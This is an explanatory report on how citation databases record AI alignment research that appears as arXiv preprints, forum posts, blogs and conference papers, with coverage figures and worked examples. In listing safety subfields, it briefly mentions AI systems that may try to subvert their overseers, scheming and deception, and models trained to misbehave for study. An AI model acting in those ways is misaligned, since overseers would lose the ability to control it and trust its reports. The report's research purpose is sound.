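# How citation databases count alignment research published as preprints, posts and internal lab documents

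## What does a citation database count?

A citation database records scholarly works and the references between them. The most important ones for this report are Web of Science, Scopus, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar. Users can count how often later works cite a paper, and add up those counts across papers to get a total for an author, a university or a company.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) briefly defines alignment research as the field dedicated to ensuring that artificial intelligence benefits humans. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), defines the technical side more narrowly, as work that aims to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Much of this work never appears in a journal. Researchers publish it as preprints (papers on a public server such as arXiv, before or without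 peer review), as forum and blog posts, and as articles on AI companies' websites, and the companies keep some of it internal. Citation indexing began with journals, so it is unclear how well it suits this field.

People count citations in the field anyway, partly because there are few other measures. MATS, a fellowship that trains new alignment researchers, advertised its summer 2026 round with more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an "org h-index" of 37 (meaning that 37 of its papers have at least 37 citations each). Citation counts also affect which countries and organisations appear to lead. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. Authors at American organisations appear on 30% of them, but on 44% of the most cited tenth. Google produced the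 most articles, but Carnegie Mellon ranks first when only highly cited articles are counted.

A citation records that one author used or discussed another's work, but it doesn't measure whether the work made anything safer. In the comments under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 training programmes, someone who appears to work for MATS argues, roughly, that counting papers and citations is useful, but that it is very hard to tell from the counts what would have happened without the programme. The commenter adds that nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term.

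Some citations are also negative. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of citations at AI conferences, describes earlier work by Catalini and colleagues, who used text analysis to identify negative citations and found that these often target high-quality findings by scholars close to the critic. It also cites evidence that an author's position in the co-authorship network affects how many citations the author gets. Even a database that counted every citation correctly would therefore be measuring attention, some of which depends on who knows whom. How accurately real databases count citations depends on how works enter them.

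### How works get into a database

The oldest way to build a citation database is to choose its sources. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, trace citation indexes to 1963, when Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations. That index is now part of Web of Science. Scopus, from the publisher Elsevier, arrived in 2004 with a longer list of journals. An in-house editorial team picks the content of Web of Science, while Scopus works with an international board of researchers. Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, describe Web of Science as the more selective of the two and Scopus as favouring a larger collection. Both include a paper mainly because someone approved the journal or conference series it appeared in.

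Google Scholar, also from 2004, uses a web crawler to fetch files from websites and a parser to extract each paper's title, authors, date and references. Nobody has to approve a journal first, but under Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, a site should consist mainly of scholarly articles, including preprints and technical reports but not news, magazine articles or editorials. Each paper needs its own web address and an abstract readable without logging in. References should be formal citations under a standard heading, without "free-form commentary". A researcher who uploads a properly formatted PDF to a personal page can normally expect it to appear in Google Scholar within several weeks.

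Google Scholar is very hard to analyse in bulk, which makes its coverage difficult to study. Visser and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they had no large-scale access to it.

A third group of databases aggregates metadata (a paper's title, authors, affiliations, date and reference list) from wherever it is available. Microsoft Academic was the big early one, though it was a hybrid because it also drew on a web search engine's index. For the years 2008 to 2017, Visser and colleagues counted 73 million documents in Microsoft Academic, 27 million in Scopus and 23 million in the parts of Web of Science they could use. Microsoft Academic's surplus included news articles and blog posts about someone's private life, but when they checked 30 documents that had no match in Scopus, 26 were scientific.

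Microsoft retired the service at the end of 2021. OpenAlex opened in January 2022 and took over the last full Microsoft corpus except the patents (*Comparison of metadata with relevance for bibliometrics between Microsoft Academic Graph*, 2022). In *OpenAlex*, Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022) present it as a response to the loss of Microsoft's data and say that all of its own data and code are open. By November 2025 OpenAlex held 271.3 million works, plus an optional 192 million records of lower quality. Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI, extracts more of its data directly from papers. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) describes a pipeline that takes in metadata and PDFs from many sources and uses software to extract each paper's text and structure.

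### Why so much hangs on the DOI

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for one digital object, usually an article, a dataset or a report. It points to metadata that include the object's current web address. Crossref, a nonprofit that started in 2000, is the main agency that registers DOIs for scholarly publications. When a publisher registers an article with Crossref, it also submits the article's metadata, which Crossref makes available for anyone to reuse.

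Open databases can exist without an editorial staff or a subscription income because they reuse metadata that publishers supply. OpenAlex gets much of its content from Crossref, which passes on what publishers send without cleaning it. If a publisher leaves out the affiliations or the reference list, databases that rely on Crossref inherit the gap. They also inherit fabricated references. Borrego and Urbano report a study of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the references in the Crossref metadata did not appear in the articles.

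The DOI also makes it easy to tell that two records describe the same paper. When Visser and colleagues matched Scopus against four other databases, they first paired documents with the same DOI and year, and only then compared volume and page numbers, authors' surnames and words from the title. At least 80% of the matches for each database came from the first pass. They were matching records with records, not references with records, but a DOI helps in the same way with both. A document without a DOI has to be matched by the less exact comparisons, if it has a record at all.

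### One citation, four chances to lose it

When a researcher publishes a paper that cites an earlier one, four things must happen before the earlier author's citation count rises by one.

The earlier paper first needs its own full record in the database, which makes it an *indexed work*. If it has none, Web of Science and Scopus still keep the citation in a *reference-only entry*. An ordinary search won't find the document, but an analyst can recover the citation with some effort. OpenAlex, according to Borrego and Urbano, leaves the reference out of the citing work's record. This kind of loss, caused by a problem with the cited work, is called a *missing cited work*.

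The newer paper also needs a record, and that record must include its reference list. Otherwise the database misses every citation the paper makes, even those to works it indexes. This is a *missing citing work*. Visser and colleagues could not find 116 million of Scopus's citation links in Crossref data from 2018, and missing reference lists accounted for 107 million of them. Publishers had never deposited the lists for 27 million of these links, and had deposited the lists for the other 80 million but kept them closed. These figures are out of date, since Elsevier, a large publisher that kept its references closed, said it would open them in January 2021.

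In November 2025, 64% of the works in OpenAlex's standard collection, or 173.5 million records, still showed no references. Some of these works surely have none, since the collection includes library guides and the front matter of journals, but others do have references. The most cited work with no references in its record is the manual for the statistical software R, which lists nine.

Even when the citing and cited papers both have good records, software still has to match each reference to the paper it cites. According to Google Scholar's guidelines, no human enters or corrects the references, and if the parser has misread a paper's title or author, correct references to that paper will fail to match. If an author then fixes the data on the website, the correction usually takes six to nine months to appear.

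Visser and colleagues compared citation links between papers that two databases both cover. Of the links in Scopus, 5.8% were absent from their Web of Science data, 10.6% from Dimensions (a commercial database that builds on Crossref) and 12.7% from Microsoft Academic. Some of these gaps were again due to missing reference lists. They set those cases aside and checked 30 of the remaining missing links by hand, 15 each for Dimensions and Microsoft Academic. In about two-thirds of them, the database had missed a genuine citation, though this fraction is rough because the sample is small.

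Matching can also add false citations. In one check of 15 links that appeared in Microsoft Academic but not in Scopus, about a third were false. Databases can also attach a citation to the wrong copy of the right paper. Borrego and Urbano found one *Nature* article with two OpenAlex records. The record under the journal's name had 3,729 citations, close to the number on the journal's own site, while a duplicate from the medical index PubMed had 66,550. Databases try to avoid this by version merging, which means treating the preprint and the published version of a paper as a single record and adding up their citations. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* page describes this kind of grouping. How well it works for the preprints and conference papers that make up so much of machine learning is a separate question.

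Finally, a citation matched to the correct paper counts towards an author only if the paper is in that author's profile. OpenAlex uses the economist Claudia Goldin as an example author search on its homepage, but Borrego and Urbano found her publications spread over three profiles. Institutional data is worse. They cite one study in which more than 60% of OpenAlex records lacked some or all of their institutional information. In another, a search for the École des Ponts, a French engineering school, found 93% of its output, but 24% of the documents in the results belonged to other institutions. Such errors barely affect a count of one paper's citations, but they matter a great deal for a claim about which institutions have the most influence.

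### Sorting the authors and measuring the spread

Any test of whether databases favour some authors over others needs groups to compare. *Academic authors* work at universities, *lab authors* work for AI companies, and *independent authors* are everyone else, including unaffiliated researchers, fellows on training programmes and the staff of small nonprofits. Studies commonly leave out the last group. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,178 safety and reliability papers to compare five AI companies with six universities, and has no category for independent authors.

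The groups also overlap. MATS pairs its fellows with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, so a paper can easily have an independent first author and a later author from a lab.

The number of citations each of those authors gets depends on a counting rule. Full counting gives every co-author all of a paper's citations. Fractional counting divides them equally, so each of ten authors gets a tenth. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) uses the fractional rule to estimate inequality in five sciences from Scopus data, with 20,000 articles per field. The choice of rule matters in alignment research, where author lists are long, because full counting favours people who are on many large teams. The 200 papers behind *What holds AI safety together?*, a map of co-authorship in the field, have 1,815 different authors at 363 institutions.

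There are two common ways to measure how unevenly citations are distributed. The simpler is the *top share*, the fraction of all citations that goes to the single most cited author or to the most cited few per cent.

The other is the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for wealth. It is 0 when all authors have equal counts and approaches 1 when one author has all the citations. The calculation ranks authors from least to most cited and plots the share of all citations that belongs to the bottom tenth, the bottom fifth, and so on up to everyone. Equal counts produce a straight diagonal, and more unequal counts produce a curve that sags further below it. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal as a fraction of the whole triangle under the diagonal.

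High Gini coefficients are normal in science. Using Google Scholar data, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) found in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* that at universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, about 65% of citations go to 10% of the scientists, while half of the scientists share 3%. An uneven distribution of citations among alignment researchers would therefore not by itself be evidence of anything odd in the field or the database.

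The Gini coefficient and the top share also don't depend on who the authors are. If the most cited lab author and the least cited independent author swapped totals, both measures would stay the same. To test a claim that databases favour one group, we would compare the group's *measured share*, the share of all recorded citations that a database credits to it, with the share it has really received.

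## How much alignment research appears outside journals and conferences?

The harm missing records can do depends on how much alignment research appears in formats that databases handle badly. The most complete count by format, from Kirchner, Smith and colleagues' *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), is now more than four years old. They tried to collect all of the field's literature, mainly because newcomers found it hard to navigate.

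### The 2022 count

Their largest source of alignment work was the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for alignment researchers that opened in 2018. In March 2022 they downloaded 2,138 posts from it, leaving out only meetup announcements. They took another 1,326 items from 14 blogs and organisations' websites. For arXiv they began with a bibliography from 2020, added papers from other reading lists and a newsletter, and dropped anything that wasn't about alignment, which left 707 papers. They found 372 more full-length manuscripts elsewhere, made up of 323 reports available only as PDFs and 49 articles from the online journal Distill.

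Taking these four groups together, forum posts and blog items made up 76% of the total and arXiv papers only 16%. (This leaves aside 23 books and about 1,500 newsletter summaries, transcripts and wiki entries, many of which describe work that appeared elsewhere.)

However, the arXiv figure was too low. Kirchner and colleagues became suspicious because the number of arXiv papers seemed to drop sharply after 2019 while the forum kept growing. The likely cause was the old bibliography, since their additions by hand hadn't kept up with newer papers.

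To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier. A language model called SPECTER converted each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for papers on similar subjects. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers to separate the known alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. On the fifth of the papers held back for testing, the classifier had an AUC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen alignment paper would score higher than a randomly chosen cited paper about three times in four. They ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept the 4,621 that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the collapse disappeared, and arXiv papers had grown about as fast as forum posts.

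| Format | Items collected by hand | Share | Items after adding the classifier's papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | 47% | 2,138 | 23% |
| Blog and website items | 1,326 | 29% | 1,326 | 14% |
| arXiv papers | 707 | 16% | 5,328 | 58% |
| Other full manuscripts | 372 | 8% | 372 | 4% |

A single correction therefore halved the combined share of posts and blog items, from 76% to 38%. (The table assumes that the classifier found only new papers. If it found all 707 old ones again, the share would be 41%.)

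The corrected figure is also uncertain. An AUC of 0.75 is enough to show that the collapse was spurious, but it's a weak basis for a count. Most papers in that section of arXiv have nothing to do with alignment, so even a low error rate could add many irrelevant papers to the count. But the test was probably harder than the real task, because papers that alignment researchers cite tend to resemble alignment papers. The classifier also searched only one section of arXiv.

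The forum and blog counts also have problems. Kirchner and colleagues checked arXiv papers for relevance individually, but they accepted nearly everything from the forum and their chosen blogs, which inflates the total. The blog items include 479 from the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and 278 from Qualia Computing, which is mostly about consciousness. Cross-posting inflates the total further, since many blog posts and reports also appear on the forum or are announced there. However, the total leaves out any alignment research in 28,252 posts from LessWrong, a larger forum with close ties to the Alignment Forum, because Kirchner and colleagues used those posts only as a comparison group. If one in twenty contained alignment research not already in the collection, that would add about 1,400 items, twice the number of arXiv papers they found by hand.

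Some of the posts have accompanying papers, so these figures also can't show how much of the material is *web-only work*, meaning research published as a forum post, blog post or lab web article with no preprint or proceedings version.

Kirchner and colleagues used the same SPECTER numbers to sort forum posts and arXiv papers into five clusters, which they named by looking at who wrote in each. Three clusters were mainly theoretical and appeared mostly on the forum: alignment foundations (the conceptual and formal groundwork), value alignment (how to understand and extract human preferences) and AI governance. The two applied clusters appeared mostly on arXiv. One covered agents, which act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement, and the other covered tools such as language models, which turn an input into an output.

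The format may have slightly influenced the sorting, because forum posts often have no abstract and their first few paragraphs were used instead. Still, the difference is plausible, and it means that a database without forum posts would miss much more of the theory than of the experiments, at least for the years before 2022.

### What the big conferences accept

The 2022 count doesn't show how many of the arXiv papers later appeared at a conference. Much better data now exist for conference papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on LessWrong in July 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each title and abstract to separate safety papers from those on neighbouring subjects such as fairness and general reliability, then assigned each safety paper to one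 of 17 subfields.

Of the 55,794 accepted papers, 2,328 were about safety. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, not counting that year's NeurIPS).

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, similarly counted safety papers at ten conferences, including several on language processing and AI ethics. They found 2,182 among 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, with the share rising from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. In the three-conference study, the shares for those two years were 0.7% and 6.1%. Both studies relied on language models that read only titles and abstracts, so they may well share some mistakes, but the close agreement between the trends is reassuring.

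The number of papers varies widely by subfield. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, has 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness 298 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) 286. These four account for almost three-quarters of the total. Only nine papers are about control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of an AI system that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, and two are about AI welfare.

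Theory is also scarce. Agent foundations has 27 papers, policy and governance has 26, and strategy and forecasting has eight, together 2.6% of the total. In the 2022 collection, alignment foundations was the largest cluster.

Format is only part of the explanation. Each paper could go into only one subfield, so some papers on control may be among the 53 on monitoring, and some on model organisms among the 34 on scheming and deception. Control is also a young topic. Even so, Arb Research's 2025 review lists 22 outputs on control from a single year, compared with nine conference papers in eight years. Some of the 22 may reach a conference later, but for now, anyone looking only at these three conferences would miss most of the work on control.

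*How much of ML research is about AI safety* leaves out rejected papers and work that nobody submitted, including workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. It describes this excluded work as "a large part of safety work", and recommends reading the results as a picture of how safety fits into wider AI research, not as a study of the safety field. The conference papers also come largely from different people, as only about a quarter have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder.

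### Newer counts

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 count by format for 2025 or 2026, or published recent yearly totals for the Alignment Forum. The existing lists are partial, and most cover papers much better than posts.

The annual review from Arb Research comes closest to answering this, because it collects both papers and posts. According to its *Methodology* page, the team searched arXiv for phrases such as "AI safety", and added all papers by about 120 researchers, all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts on AI. This produced about 3,300 candidate links, of which roughly 800 ended up in the review, up from about 200 in the 2023 edition and 300 in the 2024 edition. The team attributes the increase partly to looking harder. It also says the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things someone could already write a paper about, so informal work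 is probably still under-represented.

The review has no totals by format, but the titles often indicate it. About half of the 14 outputs that Arb Research lists for Google DeepMind appear to be forum posts or web articles. That's a small sample from one company, and some of those posts accompany a paper. Classifying all 800 outputs would also require checking the entries by hand, because some titles may be wrong. Someone from AE Studio, whose work has its own section, commented on the review that all three titles listed there looked invented, although the links were correct.

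Other lists depend on citations to find the literature. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, also from 2026, describes a database of almost 4,000 papers. Its creator started from about 350 papers, gathered about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude models to select those clearly about safety. This method can hardly find work outside the citation system, and the creator acknowledges that blog posts and anything without an arXiv version are under-represented.

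Even where an arXiv version exists, it may be incomplete. A former member of the team behind Transformer Circuits, a website for Anthropic's interpretability research, commented that the web pages have many extra results. The site also publishes monthly updates, which the commenter considered valuable.

These 4,000 papers can't be reliably compared with the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro found at conferences, because the two projects used different definitions and nobody has matched the lists paper by paper. The totals therefore don't show that nearly half of all safety papers never get into a conference.

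Reviews that start from peer-reviewed work can miss much of the research on AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) left preprints and forums out of *AI Safety for Everyone*, and acknowledged that this excluded "a significant portion of the AI safety landscape". In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. For ethics, they used all 1,775 papers from two conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added papers and preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers to their earlier collection by hand, for a total of 1,780.

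The forums' share also depends heavily on how broadly "safety" is defined. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had at least one author at an American organisation. These were 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. The three-conference study found 585 safety papers from the same six years. ETO covers far more venues, but it must also define safety much more broadly. If we took its 56,000 articles as the papers, the 3,464 forum posts and blog items from the 2022 collection would be only about 6% of the combined total. The dates don't match, so this only illustrates how easily a change of definition can make the forums look either central or negligible.

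### A post is not a paper

All of these percentages count a forum post and a paper as one item each, though a post is usually a smaller piece of work. Kirchner and colleagues call posts "shorter communications" and found that most had a single author or a team of fewer than five, while some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. Part of this difference is artificial, since some forum users couldn't list co-authors until 2019. Some work published outside journals and conferences is much longer than a typical post. Arb Research points out that much of OpenAI's public safety work is now in its system cards, which are reports of about 60 pages that accompany new models. A simple count treats one of these as equal to a short blog post.

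If the average post or blog item contains *w* times as much research as the average paper, then the posts' share of the research in a collection of *P* posts and *A* papers is *wP*/(*wP* + *A*). The table shows this share for the 2022 collection, with arXiv papers and other full manuscripts counted as papers.

| Research in a post, relative to a paper | Posts' share, papers collected by hand | Posts' share, with the classifier's papers |
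|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76% | 38% |
| One half | 62% | 23% |
| One quarter | 45% | 13% |
| One tenth | 24% | 6% |

The share of alignment research that appears outside journals and conferences could be anywhere from a small minority to a large majority, mostly because the true number of alignment papers on arXiv and the value of *w* are not well known.

One crude way to estimate *w* is to compare amounts of text. StampyAI, a volunteer project, maintains the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, an expanded successor to the 2022 collection. It contains 14,271 documents from forums, arXiv, blogs, lab websites and video transcripts. Its description doesn't break this total down by source, but an older file listing for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* gives the size of each part. Of about 440 megabytes, arXiv papers take up 117, or 27%. The Alignment Forum takes up 80, LessWrong 56, the Effective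 Altruism Forum 29 and blogs 56, together 50%. Most of the rest is miscellaneous documents that someone picked individually.

So there is roughly twice as much text from forums and blogs as from arXiv, whereas the hand-collected part of the 2022 data had about five times as many items. We'd expect this if posts are shorter than papers. But the two collections differ, so this isn't a proper estimate of *w*. StampyAI includes only selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, its "blogs" include research pages from OpenAI and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits, and the files contain some metadata as well as text. One of the dataset's maintainers said in 2026 that this public copy was out of date.

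A post's length is a poor guide to its importance. Defenders of the forums can argue that some posts started lines of research. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the case for model organisms as a research programme in a 2023 Alignment Forum post. Kirchner and colleagues describe alignment foundations, most of which is on the forum, as the historical origin of the field. Posts can also show that a line of research is losing support. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used one to report negative results for sparse autoencoders, then a popular technique, and to say that it was giving them lower priority. Counting posts like these as a tenth of a paper each would greatly understate their importance.

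This is a good argument against giving every post the same low weight, but it doesn't show that the average post is worth as much as the average paper, because people forget the thousands of posts that never led to further work. Papers vary just as much in quality. The creator of the Claude database thinks that most of its nearly 4,000 papers are not substantive, and that their authors wrote them to advance academic careers.

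To weight the formats fairly, researchers would first have to link each post to any paper that grew out of it, so that the same research counts only once. They could then draw a random sample from each format and ask experts to rate how much each piece contributed, ideally from summaries that hide where it appeared. The average rating multiplied by the number of items would give each format's share. If a few founding posts account for much of the forums' value, a small random sample would probably miss them, so it would help to sample popular posts more heavily and correct for this afterwards. StampyAI's data format already has fields for votes and karma (the forums' score for posts), which would make that fairly easy. Citation counts can't replace the expert ratings, because they are lowest for the kinds of work that the databases fail to record.

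## How well do databases record preprints and machine-learning conference papers?

With the classifier's papers included, arXiv accounted for more than half of the 2022 collection, and many alignment papers also appear at machine-learning conferences. These papers should be easy to count because they have authors, abstracts and reference lists, like journal articles. The open databases find most arXiv papers. Missing reference lists and citations split between two versions of the same paper cause more of the counting problems than missing papers do.

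### How five databases treat an arXiv paper

Web of Science keeps preprints out of its Core Collection of approved journals, books and proceedings. In 2023 its owner, Clarivate, opened a separate Preprint Citation Index, where a preprint can have a full record. Citation counts from the Core Collection therefore leave out citations made by preprints. According to *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026), the preprint index handles only servers that provide DOIs. arXiv provides them, but PhilArchive, where philosophers post papers, does not.

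In 2021 Elsevier began listing preprints on authors' profile pages in Scopus, but kept them out of the main document search and authors' citation metrics. It may have changed this since.

When a journal article cites a preprint, both databases may keep the citation as a reference-only entry, which an analyst then has to find and add to the count. Their main collections don't record a preprint's own citations to journal articles. Both databases should therefore do worst on debates conducted mainly in preprints, and somewhat better on preprints that journal articles cite. Conference papers are more likely to be recorded, but only if the database covers that conference in that year.

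OpenAlex has records for nearly all of arXiv. Miura and Sakata looked up 2,633,433 arXiv preprints by DOI in an OpenAlex snapshot and found 97.4% of them. So OpenAlex will rarely miss a citation to an arXiv paper because it has no record of that paper.

The 64% figure for OpenAlex records without references overstates how often research papers lack them, because it covers every type of record. In a fairer test, described by Borrego and Urbano, Culbert and colleagues (2025) counted the references that OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus each recorded for 16.8 million recent publications indexed in all three. OpenAlex had 586 million references, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million, or about 35 per publication in OpenAlex and 43 in the other two.

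Some of this gap is only a difference in record-keeping, because OpenAlex has no reference-only entries. Culbert and colleagues also found that, in all three databases, a similar share of references led to another indexed work. So OpenAlex may record citations between well-documented papers about as well as the commercial databases do.

However, this comparison probably makes OpenAlex look better than it is for alignment research. Publications that all three databases index usually come from publishers that supply good metadata, and a typical alignment preprint has no such publisher. It would be more useful to know how many arXiv papers have an empty reference list in OpenAlex. Borrego and Urbano got the 64% figure by filtering the whole database for works with a reference count of zero. Anyone could repeat the query with arXiv as the source, but it would miss incomplete lists. Borrego and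 Urbano show one document with nine references, of which OpenAlex has five. The missing four include a book that OpenAlex indexes.

Semantic Scholar extracts references from the papers themselves, so it depends less on what publishers deposit. Its weak point seems to be recording where a paper appeared. For *MasterSet*, Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 153,373 papers from the official websites of 14 conferences and a journal. For four of the conferences, they then queried Semantic Scholar's API for every paper from each year and compared the results with the official lists.

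| Conference | Years tested | Records not on the official list | Official papers missing from the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 2010–2025 | 7,861 | 6,715 |
| NeurIPS | 2000–2024 | 2,622 | 2,105 |
| ICLR | 2013–2025 | 6,677 | 6,343 |
| ICML | 2013–2025 | 2,662 | 5,890 |
| Total | | 19,822 | 21,053 |

The official lists contain 14,281 ICML papers for these years, so the query missed 41% of them. It missed about 9% of NeurIPS papers. Much of the difference probably comes from delayed indexing, which Ratul and colleagues say caused the very high numbers of missing papers in 2024 and 2025, since they didn't test NeurIPS for 2025. But the delay doesn't explain everything, because the query also missed 427 ICML papers and 351 NeurIPS papers from 2023.

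A paper missing from these results may still be in Semantic Scholar. If its record gives arXiv as the venue, a search for ICML papers won't return it, but a search for its title will, and its citation count may be accurate. The extra records include whole proceedings volumes, workshop papers filed under the main conference's name, and duplicates of papers that have both a preprint and a published version. Ratul and colleagues don't say how many of each there are. Someone who looks up one well-known paper may never notice these errors. They matter most to an analyst who uses the interface to collect a conference's papers and then ranks their authors.

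Google Scholar is the most inclusive of the five. It extracts reference lists from preprint files and groups the versions of a paper, so a citation from one arXiv paper to another can count in full. However, Ratul and colleagues say that both Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar return inconsistent numbers of papers for particular conferences and years, though they publish figures only for Semantic Scholar.

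### Papers without DOIs

Many computer science conferences, including some of the main outlets for alignment research, don't give their papers DOIs. ICML and ICLR, for example, have traditionally published without them. Most open citation datasets store each citation as a pair of DOIs, one for the citing paper and one for the cited paper, so they leave out the citation if either paper has no DOI.

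In *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023) tried to recover some of these citations. They started from the November 2022 edition of DBLP, a largely hand-curated bibliography of computer science. It listed about 320,000 open-access conference papers, of which about 260,000 (81%) had no DOI. The share for all conference papers would be lower, because large publishers that charge for access usually register DOIs. The researchers downloaded the PDFs, extracted the references with the program GROBID, and searched DBLP for each reference, first by DOI and then by title.

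The first release covered 59,663 papers with 1,054,107 references. Of these references, 511,842 matched a paper in DBLP, or between eight and nine per citing paper. If the rest of the 260,000 papers are similar, about 2.2 million citations between computer science papers were missing from the datasets that rely on DOIs. This rough extrapolation is probably low, since about half of the references had no match. Some of those must point to books, web pages or research in other fields, but the software may have misread the titles of others.

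DOIs were found for only 366,106 of the matched references. In the other 28%, apparently neither the citing nor the cited paper had a DOI. If a conference began registering DOIs for new papers today, those papers' citations to its older papers would still be missing.

arXiv has helped with part of the problem. It greatly expanded its own DOIs in 2021 and 2022, so a conference paper that is also on arXiv usually has a DOI for at least one version. That makes the paper easier to record as a cited work. It doesn't supply the paper's reference list, so the citations it makes can still go missing.

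The losses are probably worse for recent papers. Koloveas and colleagues note that Microsoft's academic database had partly filled the gap before it closed. OpenAlex, its successor, should still have many links from older conference papers, but it needs another source for later ones. The timing is bad for alignment research because most of the safety papers at the three big conferences appeared after Microsoft's database closed.

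References are not especially hard to extract. Ratul and colleagues ran their 153,373 papers through two programs, with GROBID as the backup, and got usable text and references from all but 55, which were scanned images. The main program sometimes renumbered references, which can attach a passage to the wrong source, and sometimes misread a digit, which loses the passage. The backup handled most of those papers. So reference lists are missing mainly because of how databases collect their data, and databases could recover most of them by processing the PDFs.

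### Two versions of one paper

A typical alignment paper appears on arXiv first and at a conference several months later. Some people cite the arXiv version and others the conference version. A database that doesn't merge the two versions splits the citations between them, which makes the paper look less influential than it is.

To merge a preprint with its published version, a database has to know that they are the same paper. Preprint servers often record a link to the published version, but many links are missing. Miura and Sakata identified 1.9 million preprints, across six servers, that had later appeared in a journal. For 557,000 of them, or 29%, the server's own data had no link. They found these by looking for a published paper with the same first author and a similar title. They measured similarity as twice the number of words the titles share, divided by the total number of words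 in both, and counted a score above 0.3 as a match. Two ten-word titles with four words in common would score 0.4 and pass.

That rule can find a paper whose title changed during peer review. It can also wrongly match two different papers by the same person, since researchers often write several papers on one subject with overlapping titles. A stricter rule would make fewer false matches but miss more real ones.

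Machine-learning preprints should be harder than most to match to their published versions. Miura and Sakata found published versions using the arXiv field that holds a DOI, and an author has nothing to enter there if the conference doesn't assign one. The author may mention the conference in a comment, but software then has to interpret it.

Ratul and colleagues list the mixing of preprints and published papers among the faults of existing databases. They wanted an exact list of each conference's papers, and preprint records don't belong in one. For measuring influence, however, it makes sense to combine the citations to both versions, as long as a work that cites both counts only once.

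*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, helped make it standard practice to train AI systems on human judgements. It exists both on arXiv and in the NeurIPS proceedings. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 works cite the paper. Of these, 300 are articles whose publishers deposit their reference lists, 400 are conference papers without DOIs, and 300 exist only on arXiv. In each group, 60% cite the arXiv version and 40% the NeurIPS version.

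| How the database works | arXiv record | NeurIPS record | Merged record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every PDF and merges versions | – | – | 1,000 |
| Reads every PDF, keeps versions separate | 600 | 400 | – |
| Uses deposited lists only, merges versions | – | – | 300 |
| Uses deposited lists only, keeps versions separate | 180 | 120 | – |

The NeurIPS record in the last database shows 120 citations, or 12% of the true number. Missing reference lists account for 700 of the lost citations, and the split between the two records accounts for the other 180. An analyst can recover the 180 by finding both records and adding their counts, but can't recover the 700 from that database.

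Real databases fall somewhere between these extremes, and where they fall will differ from paper to paper. To compare them on one paper, we'd search for its title in all the databases on the same day, because the counts keep rising, and write down the count on every record that turns up. We'd also need the lists of citing works, since two databases can show similar totals while missing different citations.

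A paper that stays on arXiv is at least not split in this way. Grigori Perelman published three mathematics preprints on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal. Miura and Sakata report that the three preprints together had more than 6,000 citations by 2025.

### Whether journals cite preprints at all

Perelman is an unusual case. If authors avoid citing preprints, preprints will have low citation counts even in a database that records every citation. In a July 2026 study, Miura and Sakata mainly aimed to measure how strong this reluctance is and whether it is fading.

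They chose long-established journals with in-house editors, mainly in biology and medicine, and took the journals' references from OpenAlex. For each year, they divided preprints' share of those references by preprints' share of everything the journals could have cited. A result of 1 would mean that authors had no preference between preprints and journal articles. If preprints made up 10% of the literature but received 1% of the references, the result would be 0.1.

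The results were between about 0.05 and 0.1, so journals cited preprints 10 to 20 times less than expected from the number of preprints. Still, citing preprints had spread quickly since about 2014. At the peak in 2021, more than 18% of the articles cited at least one preprint that later appeared in a journal, and nearly 19% cited at least one that had not appeared in a journal within two years. By 2022 the preference for preprints had fallen to about half of its 2021 level, which Miura and Sakata link to a loss of trust during the pandemic.

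The study also found that a few famous preprints were not behind the rise. Each year since 2017, the most cited 1% of preprints without a journal version have received about 10% of the citations to such preprints. Earlier research put the top 1%'s share at around 17% for journal articles.

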